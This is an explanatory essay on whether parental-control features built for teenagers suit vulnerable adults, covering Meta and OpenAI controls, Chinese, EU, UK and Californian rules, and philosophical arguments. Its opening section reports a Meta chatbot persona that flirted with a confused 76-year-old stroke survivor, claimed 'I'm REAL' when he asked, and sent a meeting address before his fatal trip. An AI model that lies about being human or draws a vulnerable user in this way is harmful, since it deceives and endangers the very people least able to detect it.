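# Oversight Designed for Minors and Its Use with Vulnerable Adults

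## The parts of an oversight design and the adults in question

An oversight design is a set of product features that let a person or company monitor, limit or report on someone else's use of the product in order to protect them. AI companies built most current designs for teenagers, using age checks, linked parent accounts, limits on content and time, and alerts. Some of these controls now also apply to vulnerable adults, who are at higher risk of harm or exploitation because of impairment, illness or circumstances. Parents need no special permission to supervise their child, but adults have a legal right to run their own lives, so it is an open question how much of a design made for children is appropriate for them.

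Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, died in March 2025 at the age of 76, after setting out to meet a woman who was in fact a Meta AI chatbot. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the events for Reuters from the family's account and the chat transcript. A stroke in 2017 had left Wongbandue physically well but unable to concentrate enough to cook, and Facebook, where he wrote to friends in Thailand late at night, became his main social outlet beyond his family. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

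He had come across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta, on Facebook Messenger. His first message was the single letter T. The chatbot's replies were flirtatious from then on, even though he never asked for romance and he wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When it began writing about meeting in person, he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then sent him a New York address and a door code. Meta displayed a warning at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal an authentic profile, stayed beside the persona's picture.

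On 25 March his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. Linda hid his phone, and his son called the police. Linda said the officers told her that they could not stop him from leaving and that the most they could do was persuade him to carry an AirTag, a small tracking device. He set off for the station at 8:45 p.m., fell near a car park about two miles away, and died after three days on life support. His family found out about the chatbot only when they went through his phone the day after the fall.

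### Six parts, and which of them would have helped

An oversight design has six parts:

- The coverage rule decides whose accounts the design applies to.
- The overseer is the person who controls the settings or receives the alerts, such as a parent, a guardian or a contact the user has chosen.
- Watching gives the overseer, or the company, some view of what the user does.
- Restriction takes away or limits features, subjects or hours of use.
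- Alerts notify the overseer of a particular event without waiting for them to look.
- The way out is whatever ends the oversight, such as a birthday, an appeal or the user's own decision.

In March 2025, the child version of Meta's product might not have protected Wongbandue any better than the adult one. Meta's internal rules for its chatbots at the time classed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child as acceptable. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said in a companion story, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, that the company prohibited such conversations with minors, but he acknowledged that it had enforced the ban inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions allowing romantic role play with adults.

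Meta's teen controls have become much stricter since, so the fairer comparison is with those of 2026. Their coverage rule would still have excluded him because he was 76, however well Meta's software worked. Two Meta executives, Mosseri and Wang (2025), write in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that the company applies its teen protections to people who give a teenager's birthday and to people who say they are adults but whom its age prediction marks as probable teenagers. Age prediction is software that estimates from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18.

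If he had been inside it, with Linda as overseer, restriction would have done the most. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a help page for families, states that teenagers cannot chat with AI characters and that the general assistant will not engage in romantic conversation with them. The ban on characters would have stopped the exchange at the letter T, and even without it, the ban on romance would have stopped the exchange a few messages later.

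A time limit would have done little good and some harm. Parents can limit a teenager's use to as little as 15 minutes a day, but Wongbandue's entire correspondence with the chatbot was about a thousand words, which would easily fit into a few days at that limit. The limit would instead have cut into the hours he spent writing to his friends in Thailand.

Watching is harder to judge. Parents see up to ten topics from the past seven days and none of the messages. Meta extended this view to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). A topic appears even when the assistant declined to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Linda would probably have seen the heading "Relationships", which also covers families, friendships and parenting. She might have seen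 nothing, since very short or unclear messages produce no topic, and his were often garbled. Still, she did not know that the chatbot existed, and even a vague heading would have given her something to ask about beyond an unnamed friend in New York. He might not have answered, since he brushed off the questions she did ask.

Wongbandue's chats would not have triggered the alerts designed for teenagers. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that Meta announced in July 2026 that it would notify parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, and nothing in Wongbandue's published messages points to that risk. An alert that fitted his case would have needed a different trigger, perhaps a street address and an invitation sent to a user who has just written that he is confused. Oversight designed for teenagers ends at 18, but Wongbandue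 had no such end date, and a control switched on in his seventies could easily have lasted for the rest of his life.

Wongbandue's daughter Julie told Horwitz that her father would probably have been deterred if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Meta's published list of teen restrictions has no rule against that claim. Such a rule would need no overseer and no decision about who is vulnerable, because it can apply to every user. New York and Maine already require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person, and New York requires the disclosure at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The opening notice is the weaker of New York's two requirements, since Wongbandue had one and it scrolled out of view. A truthful answer when he asked whether the chatbot was real would have been more useful than that notice.

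This is one death, and nobody can test what would have prevented it. But in hindsight, limits on the chatbot's own behaviour look most useful, and it is uncertain at best whether giving information to a relative would have helped.

### How many older adults use chatbots

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the most recent figures for the United States. In a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 23% of people aged 65 and over said they ever use AI chatbots, and 7% said they use them daily. Among people aged 50 to 64, 42% said they ever use them. The 2024 figure for people 65 and over was 12%, but Pew worded the question differently then and asked only people who had heard of chatbots. A University of Michigan poll found in 2025 that 55% of Americans over 50 had used AI chatbots or voice assistants, but this higher figure includes younger people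 and a much older technology, voice assistants.

Only 1% of people aged 65 and over told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship, and 2% for emotional support or advice. So what happened to Wongbandue looks rare, though the survey may greatly undercount cases like his. He believed he was writing to a woman, and someone who believes that will not report using a chatbot for companionship, or perhaps at all. Such surveys presumably also miss many people with moderate or severe dementia, who are unlikely to complete a questionnaire.

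Age is a poor guide to who is vulnerable. Most people over 65 have no serious cognitive impairment, while bipolar disorder and schizophrenia usually begin in the teens or early adulthood. Chatbot use is also heaviest at those ages. Among Americans under 30, 66% use chatbots and 20% have turned to one for emotional support.

### Four patterns of ability over time

A child's ability to make decisions grows over time, though unevenly, and parental controls rely on that growth. In vulnerable adults, this ability can follow at least four other patterns.

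An intellectual disability begins before adulthood and affects both reasoning and everyday skills. Ability is broadly stable, though people go on learning, and someone who has never managed money may well learn to at 40 with good teaching. But the disability will not pass with time, so a control that makes sense only as a step toward independence does not make sense for these adults.

Alzheimer's disease causes a decline that usually takes years. Early on, a person may need help with a tax form and little else. Later, they may not recognise a lie they would once have spotted easily. Their abilities also vary from day to day, and a person who is confused in the evening can be quite clear the next morning.

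Bipolar disorder and psychosis tend to come in episodes. In a manic episode, a person may sleep very little, spend their savings and feel better than ever, so they are unlikely to welcome interference. In psychosis, a person may hold fixed false beliefs or hear voices. Between episodes, sometimes for years, many of these people make decisions as well as anyone else. Permanent controls would restrict them mostly when they do not need it.

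Delirium is a state of confusion that infection, surgery or medication can bring on within hours or days, especially in older people. It often clears once doctors treat the cause, but some patients take weeks or longer to recover, and some never fully do. A person with delirium on Tuesday may have had no impairment on Sunday, so no setting in their account would reflect it.

Lawyers and clinicians use the term "fluctuating capacity" when a person can make decisions at some times but not at others, as can happen in bipolar disorder, delirium and some dementias. A person can also have more than one pattern. People with Down syndrome have a high risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age, and dementia makes delirium more likely. Wongbandue does not fit neatly into any of the four patterns, because he had a lasting loss after the stroke and then new bouts of confusion that no doctor had yet explained.

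### What the law assumes at the start

The law covers minors because of their status, which in most countries ends at the eighteenth birthday. A parent who switches on supervision for a 16-year-old therefore does not have to show that the child makes bad decisions. Some laws make exceptions based on the individual child's understanding. English law, for instance, has let children under 16 consent to medical treatment since the *Gillick* case of 1985 if they understand enough of what it involves. Products mostly ignore such exceptions and go by the date of birth.

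For adults, by contrast, the law presumes capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, everyone must assume that an adult has capacity until someone who doubts it establishes otherwise. Age, appearance, a medical condition or an unwise choice is not enough on its own to show that an adult lacks capacity, so adults are free to make decisions that their families think foolish. State laws in the United States differ in detail but generally begin with the same presumption.

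The presumption of capacity applies to each decision separately, so proof that someone can't make one decision doesn't prove that they can't make another. A woman with moderate dementia may be unable to weigh up the sale of her house but able to say whom she wants to talk to this afternoon. The question of another person deciding properly arises only once a lack of capacity has been shown under a statutory test of whether the person can understand and use the relevant information. In many countries a court can then appoint a guardian to make some or all decisions, while supported decision-making leaves the right to decide with the person and adds chosen helpers.

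This is the background to what the police reportedly told Linda Wongbandue. Her husband was an adult, and the published account mentions no guardian and no finding that he lacked capacity. Unless an emergency gives officers special powers, a man in that position is free to walk to a railway station at night, even if it is a bad idea. If he had been 12, the police could have brought him back to his mother.

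### Vulnerable, disabled, diagnosed, incapable

Four descriptions that are often used together need to be separated, because a person can fit any one of them without having the other traits people tend to assume.

Vulnerability, disability, diagnosis and incapacity are different things. A lonely widower with an insurance payment in the bank is vulnerable in the first months after his wife's death, because fraudsters look for people like him. He has no disability or diagnosis, and he understands what a bank transfer is. A blind woman who has a chatbot read her letters aloud has a disability, but a designer can't infer anything about her judgement from it. A man whose doctor confirmed early Alzheimer's disease last week has a diagnosis, but he may still be well able to make a will or choose his friends, as he was the week before. A woman delirious from an untreated infection may lack the capacity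 to approve a payment tonight, before any doctor has seen her and with nothing relevant in her medical record.

AI safety research has trouble distinguishing between these. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots handle risks particular to older users. One example is a request for instructions on repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone unsteady on their feet. Ten models each received 500 risky prompts, and a reply passed only if it acknowledged the age-related risk and avoided enabling harm. Failure rates ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77% for GPT-4.1 mini, both 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken.

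These results show that chatbots can miss a vulnerability they could have noticed, but the standard for passing is debatable. For every model, most failures missed only one of the two conditions, and sound advice that left out age would count as such a failure. Many older people would prefer that advice. The person with the ceiling light may have poor balance but still has the capacity to decide about the light. Fan and colleagues warn against assuming incapacity and advise treating age as one cue among several. Yet their comparison of age groups describes younger adults as resisting emotional influence and older adults as open to manipulation, which is the kind of inference from age that they caution against.

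Wongbandue was plainly vulnerable, and his stroke had left an impairment, but he had no diagnosis of dementia. Nobody assessed whether he had the capacity to decide on that journey, and the evidence is mixed. He was getting lost near home and described himself as confused, but he also doubted what he was reading and asked the crucial question more than once. People with no impairment also lose their savings to invented lovers, and the law does not treat them as incapable just because someone deceived them. An assessor that evening would have had to separate the effect of his illness on his judgement from the effect of a false answer.

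## How controls for minors have reached adults

OpenAI released its first parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. According to the company's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents could filter sensitive content, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and switch off voice, memory, image generation and the use of their teenager's chats for training. By late 2026 the number of settings had grown from six to eleven. Over the same period, parts of this kind of oversight reached people well past 18. OpenAI offered some to adults, lawmakers wrote others into rules, and some families installed children's software on an elderly parent's phone.

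### What a parent can do on ChatGPT

Either a parent or a teenager can send an invitation to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other has to accept it. Each teenager can have only one linked parent or guardian, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. While the accounts are linked, the teenager can see which settings are on, but only the parent can change them. For example, the parent can turn off voice mode or the built-in browser that lets ChatGPT visit public websites. Turning off Health, a feature that draws on connected health data, also deletes the data it has synced.

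Two of the settings apply at set times. Quiet hours block ChatGPT completely during periods the parent schedules. During study hours, the teenager can still use ChatGPT, but new chats open in a tutoring mode.

Linking to a child's OpenAI account gives a parent no access to conversations, chat history or live activity. The company sends parents a brief safety notification in a few serious situations, such as a risk of self-harm, but its support staff can't provide a transcript even then. Parents using Meta's controls see more, since they get a week of conversation topics.

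The teenager can also end the link at any time. The parent then gets a notice, loses control of the settings and stops receiving safety notifications. This is unusual for a parental control, because the parent's authority over the account lasts only as long as the teenager accepts it. The arrangement relies on the notice to discourage unlinking, since a parent finding out matters a good deal to a 15-year-old who lives at home.

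Unlinking doesn't give the teenager an adult account, though. OpenAI applies a separate set of protections, now called ChatGPT for Teens, to eligible accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18, whether or not a parent is involved. One is a filter that makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, dangerous challenges, extreme dieting, and romantic or violent role play. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that teenagers can't turn this filter off themselves. For these accounts, OpenAI also instructs the model not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

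### Turning 18 with an intellectual disability

These controls end when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes the procedure, which the company is still rolling out. The account holder gets about a week's notice and then a reminder, and any linked parent is also told. On the day of the change, the parental link, quiet hours and safety notifications end, and the content filter turns off.

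In a hypothetical case, a young woman with Down syndrome has used ChatGPT since she was 15. Her father blocks it after ten at night because she would otherwise stay up, and he keeps the content filter on because she once mistook a violent role play for a real threat. When ChatGPT starts treating her as an adult, her understanding is the same, but her father can no longer block it at night, and the filter that limited such role play is off.

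OpenAI has good reasons for removing the controls. She is now an adult, the law presumes that she can make her own decisions, and many 18-year-olds with an intellectual disability will be glad to be rid of a curfew. If the company kept the controls on because of her diagnosis, it would be treating her as incapable before anyone had shown that she was.

She can also get some of the controls back. She can turn on the filter herself, although OpenAI warns that this doesn't restore every teen protection. She can also accept a new invitation from her father. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an adult can reinstate parental controls at any time. But OpenAI elsewhere describes parental controls as a feature for teenagers, and its help pages don't explain which settings a parent could lock on an adult's account or whether the safety notifications would resume.

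If reinstatement works much as the original link did, it suits someone who understands it. The young woman decides that she wants ChatGPT to close at ten, her father manages the setting, and she can end the arrangement at any time. This makes it an agreement between two adults, even if the menu label is still "parental controls".

The control suits other people less well. Someone with a more severe disability may press "accept" because her father asked her to, without understanding what she has agreed to. Someone who fully understands may unlink on the first night she wants to stay up, which is her right, even though the control was meant for such nights. A court-appointed guardian would apparently also need the person's acceptance, since the help pages describe no other procedure.

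At present, OpenAI gives her a week's notice that all of her father's settings will end, and afterwards she has to know which menu to look in to restore any of them. A modest improvement would be to ask her during that week, in plain words, which settings she would like to keep. The choice would still be hers, and she could make it while the settings were on and she could judge what they did for her.

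### What OpenAI offers to adults in general

Adults with no link to a parent can still use parts of the design. They can turn on the content filter in their own settings, where it is available. Since May 2026, they have also been able to name a person whom OpenAI may notify if a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this feature as building on the notifications for parents. The contact cannot control quiet hours, the filter or any other setting.

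It makes sense that OpenAI adapted the alert, but not quiet hours, for adults. An alert leaves an adult's everyday use alone until something seems badly wrong, while quiet hours restrict it every night. But the alert covers only suicide risk, so it could miss a person who is losing their savings.

### China's draft and the rules that replaced it

China came closest to writing oversight designed for children into law for older people. On 27 December 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning products that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Article 11 would have required companies to collect the details of guardians and emergency contacts from both children and older users at registration. The draft didn't define an older person,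 but China's law on the rights of the elderly starts at 60, so a 60-year-old who still ran a business might have had to register a contact just as a 12-year-old would.

Five government departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated them in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), matches that translation on the articles relevant here. The treatment of older people changed a great deal between the draft and the final measures.

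| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Measures in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must supply a guardian or emergency contact | Minors and older users | All users |
| When the company must contact that person | When any user states a plan for suicide or self-harm; for older users, also when life, health or property is in danger | When any user clearly shows an extreme threat to life or health, such as suicide or self-harm, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss |
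| Human staff taking over the chat | Required when a user states a plan for suicide or self-harm | No such rule |
| Simulated relatives | Ban for older users | Ban for minors, which also covers simulated partners |
| Other duties toward older users | Guidance on naming a contact; access to psychological or emergency help | Guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings, prompt replies to questions and requests for help |

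Article 15 of the final measures, which covers older people, no longer mentions the emergency contact, but Articles 12 and 13 extend it to everyone. A 30-year-old who loses a large sum to a fraudster now triggers the same call to that contact as an 80-year-old. This removes the assumption that people need a guardian because they are old, but it also gives every adult who uses such a service a potential overseer. Adults on ChatGPT can choose not to name a contact, but the Chinese text offers no such choice.

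The measures have an advantage over OpenAI's alert in covering financial loss, because fraud is one of the main dangers for a confused or lonely person. They do not specify what the contact should be told. Article 13 requires companies to protect privacy while they look for risks, and Article 16 generally forbids them to pass a user's conversations to third parties without explicit consent, so the contact will presumably learn that something is wrong without seeing the chat.

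The rule on simulated relatives was ambiguous from the start. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, which includes an English translation of the draft, described the rule as a ban on simulating family relationships for older users. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, described it as a ban on imitating the user's own relatives. Under this narrower reading, a company could not have offered a widow a copy of her late husband but could have offered her an invented sister. Under the broader reading, offering "Big sis Billie" to a man of Wongbandue's age would probably have been illegal.

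The final text allows virtual husbands or daughters for older adults but not for teenagers. This is the more defensible line, since a widow who knows she is talking to software is entitled to find comfort in it. Users who don't know remain a problem. Article 18 requires companies to tell all users that they are dealing with AI. Combined with the duty in Article 15 to answer older users' questions promptly, this should mean that a man who asks whether his companion is real gets a truthful answer.

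The final measures also dropped the draft's rule on human staff taking over a conversation. Singer and Sheehan called the requirement logistically complicated. They also cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The final measures call for "necessary" intervention and leave the method to the company.

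The remaining protections specifically for older people are weak. On-screen warnings are easy to overlook, and only people who ask for help get it promptly. However, companies must cover their protections for older users in the safety assessments they submit to regulators. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that harm someone's life or health, so a large company has more to fear from an order to suspend its service.

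Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the measures identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and propose considering a person's mental condition as well. Age misses a 25-year-old in a manic episode. Article 13 might still protect him if he told the chatbot that he was emptying his bank account, because it depends on what is happening to him rather than which group he belongs to. A rule based on mental condition would need someone to judge that condition, and a chatbot company has little evidence of it except his messages.

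### Rules in Europe, the United Kingdom and California

The European Union's AI Act restricts AI systems but doesn't appoint anyone to monitor the user. Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies where the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so it doesn't require intent and is broader than Geopolitechs' example of knowingly targeting such weaknesses.

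Much will depend on what counts as exploiting a vulnerability. A chatbot that flirts with every adult in the same way may do the most harm to someone with a brain injury. That person's lawyer would argue that the chatbot exploited the injury, and the company would reply that its product had no information about the injury. The listed grounds also fit temporary conditions badly. Delirium after an operation is unrelated to a person's social or economic situation and usually passes too quickly to count as a disability.

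Early versions of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Bill required the largest platforms to address material that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics argued that companies would respond by removing lawful speech, and in November 2022 the government announced that it would replace the duty with optional tools for adults. The Online Safety Act 2023 therefore requires the largest platforms to offer adults optional features that reduce their exposure to certain material, such as posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. Platforms must also protect children from the most harmful material, and children cannot opt out of that protection.

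ChatGPT's content filter follows the same pattern. It is locked on for teenagers and off for adults unless they turn it on. This works well for people who know what they want to avoid, but does little for a man with dementia who doesn't know the feature exists, and the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for turning it on for him. Parliament also wrote these duties for services where users share material with each other, so they mostly don't apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

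California's SB 243, in effect since the start of 2026, covers companion chatbots and gives extra protection only to minors. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break, Geopolitechs reports. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. Adults get the law's general protections, which include referral to crisis services when there is a risk of self-harm. China's break reminder appears after every two hours of continuous use and applies to users of all ages.

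SB 243 also lets people sue companies for damages. Singer and Sheehan contrast this with China's reliance on regulators and detailed technical requirements, and note that neither approach has been tested at scale. The right to sue helps less when someone can't recognise that a chatbot has harmed them or can't instruct a lawyer. A relative may have to bring the claim for them after the harm has happened.

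### Families who manage a parent's screen

Some of the strictest oversight of adults comes from their own children. *No iPad Till After Dinner, Mom* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises Jessica Lucas's October 2026 report on the practice for *New York* magazine. Some of the people Lucas interviewed regularly reset their parents' recommendations or unsubscribe them from fake news channels. Others have set their parents up with teen accounts or monitor their activity in secret.

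Daniel, a 39-year-old from Virginia, manages the video feed of his widowed mother, who is 81. Videos about crime had made her afraid to walk around her building complex. Every few weeks he quietly unsubscribes her from conspiracy and pseudoscience channels but leaves the balance exercises for seniors. He also searches for videos of gardening and cats and "likes" them in her name, hoping the algorithm will recommend more of them. He paid for an ad-free subscription after an ad led her to buy life insurance she didn't need. The frightening videos still return within weeks if he does nothing.

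Daniel's 81-year-old mother is plainly worse off for what she watches, and it is easy to sympathise with him. But he is choosing videos for her, apparently without her knowledge, and nothing in the published excerpt suggests that she lacks the capacity to choose her own. She has fewer safeguards against her son's oversight than a 15-year-old whose parent sets ChatGPT's controls, because the teenager has to accept the link and can see every setting.

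Daniel's mother's feed also keeps undoing his work, which suggests that the fault is in the product. In *The Adult Children Cleaning Up Their Parents' Feeds* (2026), the technology writer Nick Heer similarly argues that rules based on age are insufficient and that people should expect more from the companies that run the feeds. A platform could let Daniel's mother clear the history behind her recommendations with one button, without either of them having to prove anything about her mind.

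Another passage that Heer quotes presents a harder case, that of Anne, a 55-year-old writer whose mother, Rosa, has given up crosswords, newspapers and books for her phone. Anne says that a younger Rosa would not have wanted this for her later life. She may well be right, but people's tastes change, and a dull pastime is not evidence of incapacity. If Rosa had said years ago that she wanted someone to step in, Anne would have a better claim to do so than her own disappointment gives her.

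Teen accounts are a particularly clumsy way to protect vulnerable adults. An 81-year-old presumably needs a false date of birth to get one. If the account gives her age as 15, any product that lifts its protections at 18 will remove them after three years, whether or not she still needs them. Until then, the account may block things she has every right to see.

Families can have much stronger grounds than Daniel's. MarketWatch's *Worse than taking away your parents' car keys?* (2026) describes Elliott Appel, whose father had dementia, cancer, and mental-health and addiction problems. Appel found odd withdrawals from his father's bank account, a $1,000 cheque to a neighbour and more than $1,000 in fees for insufficient funds. When his father lost his phone during a hospital visit, Appel replaced it with one on his own plan and installed child-protection software before handing it over. He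 told MarketWatch that it didn't feel good but was the least bad option. The family decided against cameras in the father's flat, which they all thought went too far.

Appel considered applying for guardianship and paid a lawyer for a consultation, but decided it would add bureaucracy and change nothing, because his father would still do as he pleased. MarketWatch reports that most families settle such matters without a court, though it gives no figures. Avoiding court spares everyone expense and distress, but it also means that nobody outside the family checks whether the software is necessary or should later be removed.

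Jen Eaves took a more gradual approach with her mother, who had had a stroke, was buying suspicious health supplements and had accidentally opened a new credit card while placing an Amazon order. Eaves asked how her mother could stay in control and be safe, and they settled on monitoring software for now. Eaves works in marketing for Aura, a company that sells identity-theft monitoring, so she is not a neutral source. She says her mother has come to accept handing these matters over to her, but her mother's account might differ. Even so, a conversation like this gives the older person a chance to refuse, which secret management does not.

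These families are short of better tools, and researchers pointed out the gap ten years ago. In 2016 Anne Marie Piper and colleagues at Northwestern University ran focus groups with 20 people who cared informally for someone with Alzheimer's disease, another dementia or a similar condition. A press release on Newswise describes four kinds of help that these caregivers gave with the internet:

- They guided, for example by typing a search or working the mouse.
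- They stimulated, with brain games, news and family photographs.
- They connected the person with others, often through Facebook.
- They protected, with spam filters, strict privacy settings and a watch for financial threats.

Software made for parents mostly restricts what a person can do. Appel could block a number on his father's phone, but the software he described did nothing to help his father find a photograph or write to a friend. Piper argued that email and social media gave caregivers no good way to "come alongside" a person with an impairment and keep them active online. Her team suggested family accounts and a system that would hold a risky transaction for the caregiver to review, for example after someone had disclosed a credit card number. Holding a single payment restricts a person far less than taking over a phone, although Piper acknowledged that it raises the question of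 who controls someone's online life.

The team also warned that vulnerability can be temporary, as in a gradual recovery after a stroke, and that a person's needs may shift from day to day or even moment to moment. Parental settings are designed for needs that change much more slowly and in one direction. The study was small. Because all 20 participants were caregivers, it can show what they found difficult but not how much help or monitoring the people in their care would have accepted.

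## Whether the reasons for overseeing children apply to adults

Elliott Appel put child-protection software on his father's phone for roughly the reason a parent would: his father was losing money and seemed unable to protect himself. That reason rests on an argument that philosophers have discussed since at least the nineteenth century. Set out in steps, the transfer argument runs:

1. Adults may oversee children because children judge risks poorly.
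2. Some adults judge risks just as poorly.
3. Like cases call for like treatment.
4. So it is permissible to oversee those adults in the same way.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill had an imaginary opponent make a version of this argument. Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good is a reason to persuade him or plead with him, but not to force him. Mill did not apply this rule to anyone under the legal age of adulthood. His opponent asked why protection should end at that age, when some "persons of mature years" are "equally incapable of self-government". Mill replied that society already controls everyone throughout childhood. He argued that if it lets many of them grow up unable to think ahead, it has itself to blame and should not ask for more power.

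Mill was thinking of gamblers and drunkards, and his reply suits them better than it suits people with an impairment, because no schooling prevents Alzheimer's disease. His reason for exempting children, that they still need others to care for them, also fits some adults. But Mill applied the same reason to whole societies he considered backward, and defended despotism over them as long as it aimed at their improvement. Few readers would accept this view now, and it is a warning about how far a comparison with children can be stretched.

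Suppose three people sort the same twenty messages into fraudulent and genuine, and each gets eleven right. Hannah is 15 and lives with her parents. Colin is 45 and has an intellectual disability; he works at a garden centre and rents a flat with his girlfriend. Ruth is 80, a retired bookkeeper with moderate dementia, and lives in a house she owns. All three talk to a chatbot late at night and want to send $400 to someone they have met online. If the transfer argument is sound, Colin's sister and Ruth's son may do whatever Hannah's parents may do about this.

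### Whether poor judgement is the reason

In *On Becoming an Adult*, Franklin-Hall (2013) uses the term "Standard View" for the idea that children differ from adults because they cannot yet govern their conduct by reason. On this view, age matters only as a rough sign of that ability. He thinks the view explains why a parent may overrule a six-year-old but does not explain well why a parent may overrule an adolescent. He cites the psychologist David Moshman, who reviewed the research and knew of no form of knowledge that is routine among adults but rare among adolescents. Moshman found that people over 12 vary enormously in how they think, and that age accounts for surprisingly little of the variation.

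If poor judgement were the only reason for parental controls, parents would have to lift them from many 15-year-olds, or somebody would have to impose them on many ordinary adults, and hardly anyone proposes either. A mother may be stricter with her 16-year-old than with her 22-year-old while admitting that the younger one is more sensible. Teenagers' brains are still developing, but Franklin-Hall points out that brain imaging shows development continuing into the mid-twenties, which gives no particular support to 18 as the dividing line.

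Tamar Schapiro reaches a similar doubt with a different argument. *What is a child?* (1999) describes treating someone like a child as treating her as if her life were not quite her own to lead, which is presumptively wrong unless she really is a child. *Childhood and Personhood* (2003) distinguishes two things people may mean when they say that children lack reason. They may mean that children make bad choices, or that children's choices are not yet fully their own.

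Schapiro argues that making bad choices does not by itself give anyone else authority over a person. An injured adult can refuse life-saving treatment, and an illiterate adult can turn down reading lessons, but a child has to go to school. A father may insist that his two-year-old wear warm pyjamas on a cold night. If he tried to force them on his wife, she could rightly complain that he was treating her like a child, even if she was cold all night without them.

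Schapiro therefore bases the argument on whether a decision is the person's own. On this view, a small child has not yet developed a settled standpoint from which to accept or reject her impulses. Schapiro compares her to a severely depressed friend who wants to quit a job she normally enjoys. The friend is no longer herself, so overruling her, like overruling the child, is not straightforwardly overruling her own decision.

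On this account, Colin's score of eleven out of twenty gives his sister no authority over him. He is a poor judge of messages, but his choices about his job, his girlfriend and his evenings express preferences he has held for years. Ruth resembles the depressed friend some of the time. If she sends $400 because she has forgotten that she sent it yesterday, the payment may not reflect what she wants. Her saying that she can't stand her nephew probably does reflect how she feels.

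Hannah is the difficult case for Schapiro, who describes adolescents as people "in search of themselves". Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, objects that this is equally true of many people in their twenties, and of tech executives having a mid-life crisis in their forties. Nobody has the right to impose a curfew on those executives. Schapiro's account also seems to class some adults as children for life, if disabilities far more severe than Colin's keep them from ever developing a settled standpoint. But Schapiro also holds that adults earn their authority over children only by using it to help them toward governing themselves, and an overseer who simply kept features switched off for forty years would not meet that condition.

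Schapiro concedes that parents mostly think about skill. A parent deciding whether a child may drive considers how likely she is to crash, not whether the crash would truly be her own act. Schapiro replies that skill becomes relevant once something else has put the parent in charge. If she is right, the transfer argument is wrong about why Hannah's parents have authority, because her skill helps them decide how strict to be but doesn't give them that authority.

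### Whether the same score means the same problem

Some adults judge risks as poorly as children, and people with advanced dementia can judge them far worse than a typical 15-year-old. But Hannah, Colin and Ruth could each have sorted eleven of the twenty messages correctly for different reasons. Hannah hasn't met many liars yet. Colin finds long messages hard to read, and might have sorted sixteen correctly if someone had read them aloud. Ruth spots a fraud about as quickly as she did at work, but forgets by the afternoon that she spotted it.

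Hannah needs experience, which she will get. Colin needs a product that reads to him or uses shorter sentences. Ruth needs one that records what she decided this morning and shows it to her when the next message arrives. A chatbot that shuts down at ten every night would meet none of these needs.

### What a child's future justifies

Franklin-Hall's own explanation of parental authority is based on a person's stage of life. He distinguishes control over particular choices from "life authorship", which is control over the direction of one's life as a whole, including what work to do, whom to live with and what to believe. Hannah's parents can limit her particular choices without denying that she has a life of her own to lead, because everyone knows that the limits will end in a few years. She also hasn't yet built a career or household that the limits might disrupt. So her parents may hold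 her to a higher standard than an adult with the same abilities, if they can expect the limits to benefit her. Franklin-Hall accepts that a competent teenager who is expected to die young should get adult freedom sooner than her peers, because she is not at the beginning of her life.

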